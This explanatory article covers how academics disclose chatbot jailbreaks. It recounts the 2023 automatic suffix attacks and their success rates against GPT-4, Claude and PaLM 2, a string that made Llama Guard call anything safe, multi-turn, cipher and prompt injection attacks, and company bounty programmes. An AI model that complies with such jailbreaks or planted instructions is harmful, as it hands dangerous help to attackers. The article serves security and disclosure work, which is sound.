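# Responsible disclosure when academics break chatbot safeguards

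## Chatbot safeguards, jailbreaks and how security researchers report flaws

Responsible disclosure means telling a product's maker about a flaw privately, allowing some time for a repair, and then publishing. Security researchers developed the practice for ordinary software over several decades, with much disagreement. Since 2023, university researchers have also applied it to methods of making chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini give help that their developers meant them to refuse. Whoever finds such a method has to decide whom to tell, how long to wait and how much of it to publish. Many security people now prefer the term "coordinated disclosure", because "responsible" implies that anyone who publishes early is irresponsible.

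### What protects a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that developers adjust by training it to predict text. After this training alone, a model will continue almost any text, including instructions for making a poison. Developers therefore add refusal training. They collect harmful requests, pair them with refusals, have people or other models rate the answers, and adjust the weights until the model is likely to refuse. The model acquires a tendency to refuse, but it contains no list of banned subjects that an engineer could correct. Its refusals depend on how closely a new request resembles the training examples, so it may answer a harmful request that differs too much from them.

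Many companies also use classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests before the chatbot answers, or answers as they come out, and block whatever they score as too harmful. Engineers can retrain and deploy a classifier much faster than they can retrain the chatbot. The threshold for blocking is hard to set, because tightening it blocks more legitimate requests, such as those from chemistry students, and loosening it lets more harmful ones through. To get past both the chatbot's own safeguards and the classifier, an attacker needs an input that gets the chatbot to comply without triggering the classifier.

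Account monitoring acts on users after they have sent their requests. Staff and automated systems search usage records for signs of misuse, such as two hundred blocked requests from one user in an evening, and close the account. This does not undo any answer the chatbot has already given. It is also hard to tell a graduate student who is measuring how well refusals hold from somebody who wants the answers, since both send harmful requests in bulk.

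Which of these safeguards exist depends on who runs the model. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer controls every layer and can change any of them quickly. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but refusal training is the only safeguard included in the download. Classifiers and monitoring exist only if whoever hosts the copy adds them, and a user with some skill can retrain the copy to remove the refusals. The developer cannot recall or update copies that people have already downloaded.

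### Jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and transfer

A jailbreak, which some sources call a "bypass", is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards exist to block. A narrow jailbreak works for one question or a few closely related ones, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Someone attempting something difficult has dozens of questions and follow-ups, and with narrow jailbreaks has to find a new trick for each. A universal jailbreak removes that work and is also much easier to write down and share.

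An attack is universal if it works for many requests, and it transfers if it also works on models other than the one it was built on. Open-weight models are well suited to building attacks because anyone who has the weights can calculate how each small change to an input affects the chance that the model will comply, and can automate the search for changes that raise it. Outsiders see only a closed model's answers, so an attacker searches on an open-weight model and then tries the result on the closed one. The suffix attacks of 2023 did this with automatically found strings that the attacker adds to a request. The usual explanation for why this can work is that models from different companies learn from overlapping text and similar refusal examples, and some open-weight models even learn from a closed model's answers, so they end up with similar weaknesses. This explanation is plausible but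 not settled. Transfer is also inconsistent, and an attack that succeeds nearly every time on the original model may seldom or never succeed on another.

For disclosure, transfer means that one finding can concern several companies at once. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a study of twelve systems for reporting AI flaws, found that the organisations receiving reports do not by default pass them on, so the finder has to notify each affected developer separately. (Their phrase "universal flaws" refers to flaws that affect many systems, which is closer to transfer than to universality in the sense used here.)

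### Secrecy, full disclosure and the deadline

The software industry had this argument first. In the early years of computer networks, people who found a bug wrote privately to the vendor, the company that made the product, and hoped for a fix. From 1988 they could also report it to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, whose staff checked reports, alerted vendors and published the details once a fix existed. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in his newsletter that vendors had no reason to hurry because CERT/CC waited for the fix, so many flaws stayed open for years (Schneier, 2001). He added that some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public.

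Researchers reacted with full disclosure. They posted everything, often with working demonstration code, to mailing lists such as Bugtraq, and vendors who had ignored private letters rushed to fix flaws that the press was now covering. Attackers read the lists too. After a year of damaging computer worms, Microsoft's Scott Culp argued in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) that the worms' writers "needed help" and that security researchers had given it to them by publishing blueprints. Schneier replied that flaws exist whether or not anyone publishes them, that attackers have sometimes known of them for months beforehand, and that vendors dismiss any report without code as theoretical. Levy (2001), Bugtraq's long-time moderator, also supported full disclosure but called it "a necessary evil".

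The most useful way to frame the disagreement is still Schneier's graph of danger against time over the life of a flaw. Danger rises as more people learn of the flaw, jumps when somebody writes a tool that unskilled people can use, and falls, though never to zero, after a patch comes out. Schneier called the area under the curve the window of exposure. Both camps want to shrink it, one through secrecy, which keeps the danger low, and the other through publication, which shortens the danger by making the vendor act. The disagreement therefore depends on how much faster vendors fix flaws under pressure. When no fix is available, publication increases the danger without shortening it. Schneier made an exception for roughly that case, opposing publication of flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, when the flaws are hard to fix and their abuse would do serious harm.

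The compromise was for researchers to notify the vendor privately and set a date for publication. The interval between notice and publication is the embargo. CERT/CC (2000) told Bugtraq's readers that from 9 October of that year it would publish every reported flaw after 45 days, whether or not the vendor had a patch. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still includes this rule, but evidence of attacks can shorten the wait, and a flaw that needs a change to a technical standard can lengthen it. Schneier similarly wanted researchers to give a few weeks' warning and then publish as promised. He thought it irresponsible to distribute easy-to-use attack tools, even where demonstration code was fine.

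Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for serious flaws in widely used software, including Google's own, made 90 days the best-known disclosure deadline. Its researchers had previously spent more than a decade letting vendors set the timetable. Project Zero (2019) explained in a Q&A it has since updated that many of those fixes took over six months and some never came. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws reported under the deadline in time. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years. These are the team's own figures, with no comparison group, and the team concedes that some vendors moved its reports ahead of others that had no deadline, which may account for part of the gain.

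Project Zero publishes flaws that are still unfixed at its deadline. It argues that this barely helps attackers, because a typical report describes only one of the steps an attack needs, and anyone able to build the rest could have found another way in. The argument depends on attackers still having a lot of work to do after publication.

The team has changed its timetable more than once. Willis (2021) announced the "90+30" rule, under which a vendor that patched within 90 days got another 30 before the technical details came out, so that users had time to update. In November 2026 the team dropped the extra month. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, set a flat 90 days from the report, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028, arguing that language models now find bugs, and work out an attack from a patch, so quickly that secrecy does little good. Three days later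 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, cut its own 90-day deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), older norms depended on fixes moving at human speed and on two people seldom finding the same bug, and neither is still true. These deadlines cover bugs that Anthropic finds in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* pointed out that they do not generally apply to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic, so an academic who jailbreaks Claude generally cannot rely on them.

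Some maintainers are unhappy. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that maintainers would burn out and give up, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, which also reported one firm's count of 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, more than double the 2025 total. Stanley (2026) had already gone further in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, telling other open-source maintainers that he was tempted to assume that others could trivially find any bug a researcher had found with a language model, and to stop bothering with embargoes for such bugs.

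### One bug, from report to advisory

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a researcher feeds damaged picture files to a widely used image library until it crashes, then traces the crash to one line of code. That line uses a length written in the file without checking it, so a malicious picture can overwrite the computer's memory. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides the steps after discovery into reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

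The researcher sends the vendor a description of the flaw, the affected versions, a picture that triggers the crash and a publication date. If nobody replies, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, whose staff also try to contact the vendor and typically plan to publish 45 days after their first attempt. If the vendor does reply, its engineers open the picture, see the crash and decide how urgent the flaw is.

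The flaw then gets a public number under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, such as CVE-2020-1027, so that everyone discussing it knows they mean the same bug. Large vendors often have authority to issue numbers for their own products. CERT/CC issues one when the vendor lacks that authority or declines.

Severity gets a number too. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which an international association of security teams maintains, produces a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay inside the vulnerable component, the score is

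$$6.42\,[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)] + 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI,$$

capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. C, I and A stand for the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system, each 0.56 if the damage is total and 0 if there is none. The other four terms grow as the attack gets easier: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a user has to do something. A picture that hands over the whole program once a user opens it scores 8.8, or "high". If a messaging app opens pictures unprompted, the last term goes from 0.62 to 0.85 and the score to 9.8, "critical". (Version 4.0 replaced the formula with a lookup table but asks similar questions.)

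When C, I and A are all zero, a separate rule replaces the formula and sets the score to zero, however easy the attack. Read literally, this rule gives a zero to a chatbot that hands out forbidden instructions, since nobody has stolen data, altered anything or taken the service down. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute raised how to judge severity as one of the open questions about safeguard bypasses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Even for software, people disagree about what severity should decide. Anthropic bases its deadlines on it, whereas Silvanovich argues that it has no bearing on how likely attackers are to find the bug.

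An engineer then adds a length check to the image library, and the researcher runs the malicious picture again and confirms that nothing happens. Phone makers and browser companies build the library into their own products, so CERT/CC or the vendor tries to get them the patch privately first. An advisory follows, a public notice that gives the CVE number, the affected versions and the update to install, and usually credits the finder. The researcher may also collect a bug bounty, a payment that some companies offer outsiders for reporting flaws, often on condition of secrecy. Google's main programme has always let finders publish and asks only for reasonable advance notice. In *Expanding Transparency*, Google also undertook to publish reports itself, automatically and at least 30 days after the fix, if they arrive from December 2026 on and earn $10,000 or more.

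For all this to work, four things have to be true:

1. There is an identifiable defect. Here it is one line of code, and anyone who looks at it will agree that it is wrong.
2. One vendor is responsible for it. Phone makers may have to pass the patch along, but only the library's engineers have to write it.
3. The vendor can ship a fix, and somebody can check it. Checking is harder than it sounds: Silvanovich admits that Project Zero and vendors often go back and forth over whether a bug is fixed, particularly in code that outsiders cannot see, and the team will no longer let its deadlines depend on the answer.
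4. Users install the fix. Willis (2025) put the point strictly: until the update is on the user's device, the bug is not fixed.

A jailbreak puts the first three in doubt. Refusal is a tendency spread through the model's weights, so there is no faulty line to correct. The same attack may also work on several companies' models, and a reworded version may still get through after a company blocks the reported wording. The fourth hardly matters for a closed model, which the company changes on its own servers. It cannot hold for an open-weight model, because anyone who kept an old copy can still use it.

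## Telling the companies, then publishing: the 2023 suffix attacks and after

On Thursday 27 July 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety published an automatic way of producing jailbreaks, along with the code to run it. They had told the companies earlier that week. The attack worked on most of the leading chatbots of the time. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) explained why they published it. Other researchers have since made quite different choices about whom to tell and how much to hold back.

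Press reports from that week name four authors: Andy Zou, Zifan Wang, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson. The paper's December revision also lists Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind, employees of a company whose chatbot the paper attacks.

### How well the suffixes worked

The project started with open-weight models. In 2020 Fredrikson and others had shown that minor changes to a photograph could make an image classifier mislabel it, and the group used similar methods to get harmful answers out of Meta's open-weight chatbot. While they were discussing this, Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT, and to their surprise it worked, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*. "We didn't set out to attack proprietary large language models and chatbots," Fredrikson said, but the group now had something to report to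 the companies that made them.

The group searched for a single suffix that would work across 25 harmful requests and two or four open-weight models. They then tried the suffixes they found on the closed chatbots.

The strings did best on models that the group could search directly. One string got Vicuna, a small open-weight model, to attempt 98 of 100 harmful requests that had played no part in the search. Another got Meta's Llama 2 to attempt 84 of them, where the best earlier automatic method managed 35. For the closed models Zou and colleagues used 388 further requests:

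| Model | Request alone | One added string | Any of several strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column is the most generous to the attack, because it counts a request as answered if any one of the strings worked. For PaLM 2 the group also drew eight answers to each request and counted a success if any complied. The column is a fair measure, since a patient attacker would do much the same, but it reflects persistence more than the effect of any one string. The trade press mostly missed this. In *Researchers find universal jailbreak prompts for multiple AI chat models*, SC Media reported "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together, a figure from the paper's introduction,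 although the paper's best results for GPT-4 alone are between 47% and 54%.

An attack counts as a success here if the model made a reasonable attempt at the request, whether or not the answer was correct or would have helped anyone. When Kolter demonstrated the attack live that December, he got ChatGPT to explain how to start a car without its key and told the audience he had no idea whether the instructions were right.

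The group thought OpenAI's models probably did poorly because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Claude 2 held up much better, possibly in part because the chat version seemed to filter requests before they reached the model. The group still got past Claude 2's defenses in some cases by adding a short handwritten exchange before the request. Anthropic's low figure therefore covers only the automatic attack, and the company had as much reason as the others to want a warning.

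### A few days' notice

Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before they published. Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI heard about the methods "earlier in the week". Publication was on a Thursday, so they had about three days' notice. Metz does not mention Meta, which may have been told at another time. In his December talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023) said the companies had heard "a little bit beforehand". For a software bug, CERT/CC would have allowed 45 days and Project Zero 90. The suffixes also worked on open-weight models from smaller developers, such as Falcon and Pythia, but the group's disclosure statement names only the four large companies.

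The companies' public replies were polite and vague, and none announced a fix. Anthropic's interim head of policy told Metz that the company was researching ways to thwart such attacks and that there was "more work to be done". OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company appreciated the disclosure and was consistently working to make its models more robust. Google's spokesman said its chatbot, Bard, already had important guardrails that Google would keep improving. Google also told SC Media that it was still tuning the classifier that protected Bard and had an internal team looking for new attacks.

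At least one published string still worked on the day the paper came out. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, reported trying it on ChatGPT and getting exactly the result the paper described. OpenAI had either failed to block the string in the time available or not tried to.

Information about the following months comes mainly from Kolter, who was guessing from outside. He did not think any company had done more than add a rule matching the exact string in the press coverage, probably because so many people were pasting it in. He said that about two months before his talk, the attacks stopped working on ChatGPT for a while, and the chatbot would start to answer and then take it back. He suspected that OpenAI had added a separate moderation model and then removed it because it interfered with ordinary use, though he could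 not confirm this. Claude 1 had also become much more resistant by December, and he thought Anthropic had carried over whatever protected Claude 2. That change does not fit well with his view that the companies had done little, and there is no way to tell whether the group's report prompted it.

The group released the paper, the code, some of the working strings and a test set called AdvBench, which contains 500 harmful requests and 500 harmful passages of text. They held back other strings to limit misuse. In the paper, they avoided quoting full attack prompts and cut the dangerous details from some of the chatbots' answers. The project's web page showed fixed examples of ChatGPT's answers with and without the attack, and Zou and colleagues chose examples vague enough to do relatively little harm. The New York Times printed one of the strings.

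The same web page describes this as disclosing the research "in full", which is nearly right, though the researchers held back some strings. Withholding them protected only against people who can paste a line of text but cannot run a program. Anyone able to run the code could make new strings, and Kolter told Metz that it was possible to create as many as you want in a short time, so releasing the code was a much bigger decision than releasing the examples.

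### What notice could do for each company

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ran their own models, so within a few days they could block the strings they had seen, search their records for them and prepare a statement. Zou and colleagues warned that the examples in the paper would probably stop working. They did not expect the companies to stop the method, and said it was unclear whether anybody could. In *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier agreed that OpenAI could patch the example, "but there are infinitely more where that came from."

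Software vendors usually repair a flaw within 90 days, but an embargo of that length might have changed little here. Kolter had worked for years on the same problem in computer vision, and he told his audience that the field had made hardly any progress in ten years. The best defence in that field is adversarial training, which means attacking the model during training and teaching it the correct response each time. This makes image classifiers so much less accurate that hardly anyone accepts the trade-off.

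A few more weeks would still have helped the companies. With the code, they could have produced thousands of strings, trained a classifier on them and measured how many legitimate requests it blocked, all before the public had the same tool. The classifier might not have worked for long, but even a mediocre one on the day of publication would have been better than a rule that matched one string. The group also believed that the immediate harm was small. If so, a few weeks' delay would have done the public little harm, and the group did not explain the hurry in its published argument.

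Advance notice could help Meta less, because people had already downloaded Llama 2. Meta could train its next model differently, warn the people hosting copies and protect any service it ran itself. But an attacker with a copy could search for suffixes without sending any requests that Meta might notice. The attack made Llama 2 itself only a little more dangerous, though, because people could already remove its refusals by retraining it.

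Open weights did more damage to the other companies, because they gave the group models on which to search for attack strings. No embargo could have fixed this, because even if every open-weight developer had withdrawn its models on the day it heard about the attack, copies would have remained, and attackers could still have used them to produce strings for ChatGPT.

In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a classifier that judges whether a conversation is safe, for people who host their own copies of its models. Kolter said his group ran its search against Llama Guard the same day and found a string that made it label anything as safe. According to him, Meta replied that it had not been trying to make the classifier withstand such attacks. Attackers can practise on their own copy of an open-weight classifier for as long as they like, just as they can with an open-weight chatbot.

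### The argument for publishing in full

The group admitted that their material could help people generate harmful content. Their case for publishing it anyway, which appears in almost the same words in the paper and on the project page, comes down to five premises:

1. The technique is straightforward to implement.
2. Similar techniques had already appeared in the research literature.
3. Any dedicated team that wanted harmful content from language models would eventually discover it.
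4. Hand-written jailbreaks already circulated widely, so for the time being the release added little direct harm.
5. The risk will grow as more people use language models and let them act on their own, in some cases on material that they read from the web.

The researchers concluded that it was better to make the danger plain early, while failures still had minor consequences. The attack was simple, similar methods had already been published, and others would probably have discovered it, so secrecy would not have lasted long. Other jailbreaks were already in circulation, so losing that secrecy did little harm. An early warning was worthwhile because the risk was growing.

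Both senior authors emphasized the growing risk. Fredrikson told Carnegie Mellon University that the direct harm from a chatbot producing objectionable text "may not be especially severe", and that his concern was models running inside autonomous systems without human supervision. Kolter explained that when a company uses a language model to process documents or web pages, a stranger can plant instructions in the text, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. This is called prompt injection, and an automatic search can make the planted text more effective. He wanted the weakness to be widely known so that people would use the models only where they had proper protections or had decided that a failure would do little harm.

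The group and its supporters saw two further benefits in publication. Fredrikson thought that learning to mount an attack was the first step towards stopping it, since many defences in computer vision build directly on attacks. Somesh Jha, a University of Wisconsin-Madison professor who also worked at Google, told Metz that the paper was "a game changer" that could force the whole industry to rethink how it built guardrails. Pressure on vendors to improve is an old argument for full disclosure, though it assumes that better defences are available to them.

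The argument has several weak points, some of them in the paper itself. The claim that a dedicated team would have found the method is hard to reconcile with Zou and colleagues' statement that, as far as they knew, they were the first to show that automatically produced universal jailbreaks transfer reliably across many models. They reported that earlier automatic searches had mostly failed, and asked why attacks like theirs did not already exist. They tentatively answered that researchers had concentrated on fooling text classifiers, where a string of nonsense proves little, and that chatbots worth attacking in this way had only recently appeared. This helps their argument somewhat, because if the obstacle had only just disappeared, others were probably close behind. But the case for releasing everything within days depends on whether others were weeks or years behind, and nobody knows.

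The first three premises support describing the method, since a capable team would discover it anyway. They are much weaker support for publishing working code, which mainly helps people who would not have discovered the method themselves. The 2023 code falls somewhere between the demonstration code that Schneier defended in 2001 and the easy-to-use attack tools that he opposed, because running it takes some skill and a suitable computer, but much less skill than inventing the method.

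The suffix attacks also differed from the jailbreaks already in circulation. On the project page, Zou and colleagues described hand-written jailbreaks as laborious to make and often easy for companies to patch, whereas their own method could produce a virtually unlimited number. Publishing such a method adds little risk only if the chatbots' answers themselves do little harm. Zou and colleagues believed that about the chatbots of 2023, and so did some of their readers. Dan McInerney, a researcher at the security start-up Protect AI, told SC Media that guardrails on sensitive questions were "almost pointless" because they were so easy to get around and the information was public anyway. The fourth premise therefore depends on how capable models were in the summer of 2023, and anyone who wants to reuse the argument for a more capable model has to establish it again.

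The growing risk is a good reason to warn people early, but it can also be a reason not to publish the code. Published code stays online while the risk grows, and the researchers cannot take it back if they are wrong about how quickly defences improve.

None of the five premises involves the companies. If secrecy did so little good, telling them three days early was closer to a courtesy than a safety measure, and a researcher who accepts the argument might reasonably skip the early notice.

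### Telling nobody, and withholding the prompts

For *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) trained an open-weight model to write attack messages and ran it against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in conversations of up to ten rounds. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round. Owiredu-Ashley, who describes himself as an independent researcher, did not notify any company. He reasoned that the messages used kinds of pretext already documented in other papers, so he had no new technical flaw to report.

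He withheld the exact prompts and descriptions of two of the five harmful goals because he thought precise wording could help people misuse the chatbots more than it would help research. Researchers who want to replicate the study can ask him for the full materials, and he offers summaries of the two withheld goals to "verified" AI safety researchers. The code, scoring and conversation logs are public, without the attack prompts.

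These two decisions are hard to reconcile. Wording useful enough to keep from the public would also be useful to Anthropic, whose model fully complied with two of his five goals in the first round, and there is little reason to hide wording too familiar to interest the company. The position makes more sense as a way to save effort, since companies presumably receive many reports about well-known pretexts, and a paper based on one conversation per goal and model gives them little to act on. Still, an email takes almost no effort. Owiredu-Ashley also lists the trained attack-writing model among his releases, and it can write more such prompts, though not very reliably. In longer conversations during development, it drifted from its goal and began thanking the chatbot for its thoughtful insights.

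Both he and the 2023 group start from the claim that the method was nothing new, but the group told the companies and published nearly everything, while he told nobody and withheld the prompts.

### Two sets of materials

Schwarz (2025), also an independent researcher, tried to serve both the public and the companies by dividing his materials. *Unvalidated Trust* catalogues 41 ways in which a language model can turn a harmless-looking input into something its safeguards should have stopped. He tested most of them on models from DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, then sent the affected providers structured records of the requests and answers so that they could try to reproduce each failure.

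The public set contains his test procedure, cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules and summary figures, plus notes on what he removed. Where a model had produced something close to working code, he replaced sensitive parts, such as file paths and system calls, with neutral placeholders and kept the steps in order, so a reader can see how the failure unfolds without getting a usable tool. The restricted set holds the complete transcripts, which only the affected providers and, under confidentiality, reviewers for academic venues may see. Neither group may pass them on.

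He also offers both groups a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the files in the restricted archive. Any later change to the files would produce a different code, so a reviewer and a company can confirm that they received the same unaltered data without anyone publishing it.

This arrangement is more careful than sharing on request, and it gives the companies something to test a repair against. Its weakness is that it excludes other academics unless they happen to be reviewing the paper, so a university team that wanted to build a defence against one of the 41 patterns would have to work from the public set. A request-based system at least gives such a team access, although it leaves one author to decide who counts as a genuine researcher.

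### Longer embargoes

Some academic-style papers now give companies months of notice before publication. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes jailbreaks that use encoded text. The researchers wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May. They received no meaningful feedback and found no other way to report a jailbreak, so they emailed individual safety researchers whose addresses appeared on Anthropic's papers, one of whom replied. They also filed a report with OpenAI through a web form, and support staff thanked them and passed it on. When the researchers submitted the paper for review, they said they were withholding the findings for now because jailbreaks are "inherently complex to fix" and the companies needed significant time. The paper is dated September, at least four months after the April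 report.

A flaw that is hard to fix justifies a longer embargo if the extra time leads to a fix. Otherwise, the delay mostly keeps other researchers and the public from learning about the flaw, and the team eventually has to publish anyway. An embargo is easier to justify when the company says it is working on a fix, and Anthropic had given the team no indication that it was.

*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) combines early notice with a fairly open release. Its team sent technical reports to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026, before submitting the paper, which is dated June. The companies therefore had more than four months' notice, compared with the few days the 2023 group gave them. The disclosure process was still under way when the team submitted, and they promised to help the companies develop patches. The paper comes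 with a database of attack features and prompt templates so that others can audit and reproduce the work. As in 2023, the materials came out whether or not the companies had fixed anything.

Disclosure can lead to repairs when a flaw is definite enough to fix. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a different kind of flaw, a side channel, which leaks information through how a system behaves rather than what it says. The team began notifying 28 providers in June 2025 and held publication until November. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft deployed defences before then, while several other providers declined or never answered. The delay gave the willing companies time to finish, and publication then gave their customers useful information about the other providers.

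*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) covers prompt injection against email assistants, the kind of system Kolter had worried about two years earlier. Its team contacted 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged the problem. These included all four makers of the underlying software frameworks but only 18 of the 63 makers of finished apps. The reports led to 16 CVE numbers. None of those flaws had a fix when the paper appeared, so the team published the method but left out the CVE numbers, which would have pointed attackers to particular unpatched products. Researchers can seldom do this with jailbreaks, because there are only a handful of leading chatbots and the paper usually names them, so attackers know roughly which products to try.

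### Ethics sections, peer review and replication

Submitting to a conference or journal involves additional statements, as the two 2026 attack papers show. Both include a section on ethical considerations. The cipher team cites the Menlo Report, a statement of ethical principles for research on information and communication technology, and the other team released its prompt templates through an appendix on open science. These two kinds of statement conflict because researchers use the ethics section to explain how they limited harm, which for an attack paper often means withholding something, and the open-science appendix to explain what others can download. The second team resolved the conflict by telling the companies before releasing the templates. Schwarz's restricted set is another solution, because reviewers can check the evidence without readers seeing it.

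Peer review does not obviously make researchers disclose more. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) surveyed papers about language-model agents that carry out cyberattacks, a neighbouring field with similar dilemmas. Of the 54 papers, 27 released their source code or prompts and 27 withheld them. Some form of release was more common among preprints (68%) than among peer-reviewed papers (40%), but every paper that reported coordinated disclosure, an institutional ethics review or conditions on access was a preprint. The sample is small, and researchers in that field often have no vendor to notify, so the pattern may not carry over to jailbreaks. Still, it suggests that researchers tend to withhold material when they want to look careful. Among the papers that did so, the survey found no other concrete safeguard, such as notifying somebody or giving defenders specific advice.

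Nobody seems to have measured how much withholding prompts hinders replication, but individual papers give some idea. Owiredu-Ashley reports a jailbreak rate of 26.7%, or 4 conversations out of 15. He ran each combination of goal and chatbot once and warns readers against treating any of the figures as a stable property of a model. If the 15 conversations counted as independent trials, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson method) would run from about 11% to 52%. Somebody with the prompts could narrow that range in an afternoon by repeating the conversations a few dozen times. Without them, another researcher has to write new prompts and cannot tell whether any difference in results comes from the chatbots or the prompts.

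Schwarz loses less by withholding the high-risk wording that triggered the failures because he collected more data, with 50 or 100 trials for each test and model, and published intervals and scoring rules alongside the results. An outsider can check his arithmetic and judge whether his scoring was reasonable, but has to trust the reviewers about the wording itself.

Because earlier researchers had published their automatic methods, Zou and colleagues could compare their 2023 search with three of them and show that it was much better. They acknowledged that their method combined ingredients already in the literature, so the same openness had helped to produce a stronger attack. Other researchers then used their release. Owiredu-Ashley took some of his harmful goals from AdvBench, which was part of that release, and also used it to train the model that writes his attacks.

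Full release does not guarantee replication either. A company can change a closed model at any time, and the 2023 group expected its published examples to stop working on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Trying them a year later would have shown little about whether the original figures were right. Results on open-weight models can be checked for much longer. Anyone who kept a copy of Llama 2 can still run the 2023 code against it to check the 84% figure, and can also use the strings the code produces to get harmful answers from it.

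## Reporting privately to the company, on its terms

OpenAI and Anthropic now pay outsiders for some kinds of jailbreak if the finder first signs a secrecy agreement. In July 2024 OpenAI's bounty rules on Bugcrowd, a platform that runs such programmes for companies, still excluded jailbreaks because they were not "discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and sent finders to a separate form. The following month no technology company had a formal way to pay independent researchers for finding safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024).

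Anthropic asked selected researchers to attack a safety system it had not yet released, and offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak. It raised the maximum to $25,000 in 2025 and was offering $35,000 by March 2026. OpenAI (2025) promised $25,000 to the first person who found a single prompt that got answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions. When OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty permanent in July, it doubled the reward to $50,000.

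### The case for private reporting

The companies' best argument concerns the evidence that a finder has to collect. Nobody can show that a universal jailbreak works on questions about biological weapons without getting the answers, so a good report contains both a working tool and some of the dangerous material it produces. Project Zero can say that a typical bug report describes only one step of an attack, but that is a poor description of a report like this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, criticise the present programmes severely, yet they agree that it is unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak on social media before the company has patched it. (Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release.)

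Private programmes also help companies tell researchers from people who want harmful answers, which account monitoring cannot do. Applicants to OpenAI's programme give their name, affiliation and experience. Anthropic gives the people it accepts free access to a copy of its newest model with the classifiers switched on, for authorised testing only, and a fixed set of harmful biological questions to try. The company then knows who is asking about pathogens and why, and can compare one report with another. The questions have to stay secret, because a published list would show attackers what Anthropic worries about and would soon be useless as a test.

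In 2024 and 2025 Anthropic let testers attack its classifiers before it deployed them. Testing at that stage lets the company close a hole before the public can use it, which is impossible when researchers study products already released.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has argued that without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on a black market. This sounds right, but it depends on what such a buyer would pay, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no figure. Someone willing to sell to criminals may also be reluctant to fill in a form asking for an affiliation. The bounty probably does more to attract people who would otherwise post their jailbreak on X for attention than people who would sell it.

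Finally, reading reports takes skilled people a long time. Anthropic explained in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) that it kept the programme invite-only so that it could answer submissions promptly, though it also accepted reports from anyone who saw a universal jailbreak for biological threats posted on social media or a public forum.

### The British advice

In September 2025, two British government bodies considered these programmes in a joint post, published on the AI Security Institute's site as *From bugs to bypasses*. The institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models, and its co-author, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises the country on computer security. Their researchers asked how much of the NCSC's existing guidance on software flaws would carry over. They also drew on AISI's experience of helping to judge the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming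 Challenge, a public contest in attacking AI agents, according to Rowe in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*. They distinguished "safeguard bypass bounty programmes", which pay, from "safeguard bypass disclosure programmes".

They were broadly in favour. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the benefits they expected were safeguards that stay fit for purpose after release, a habit of responsible disclosure, more involvement from the security community, and practice for researchers. They also warned that sorting and managing reports could be expensive. A developer should have mature security management before it invites reports, or it may mishandle the bypasses it receives.

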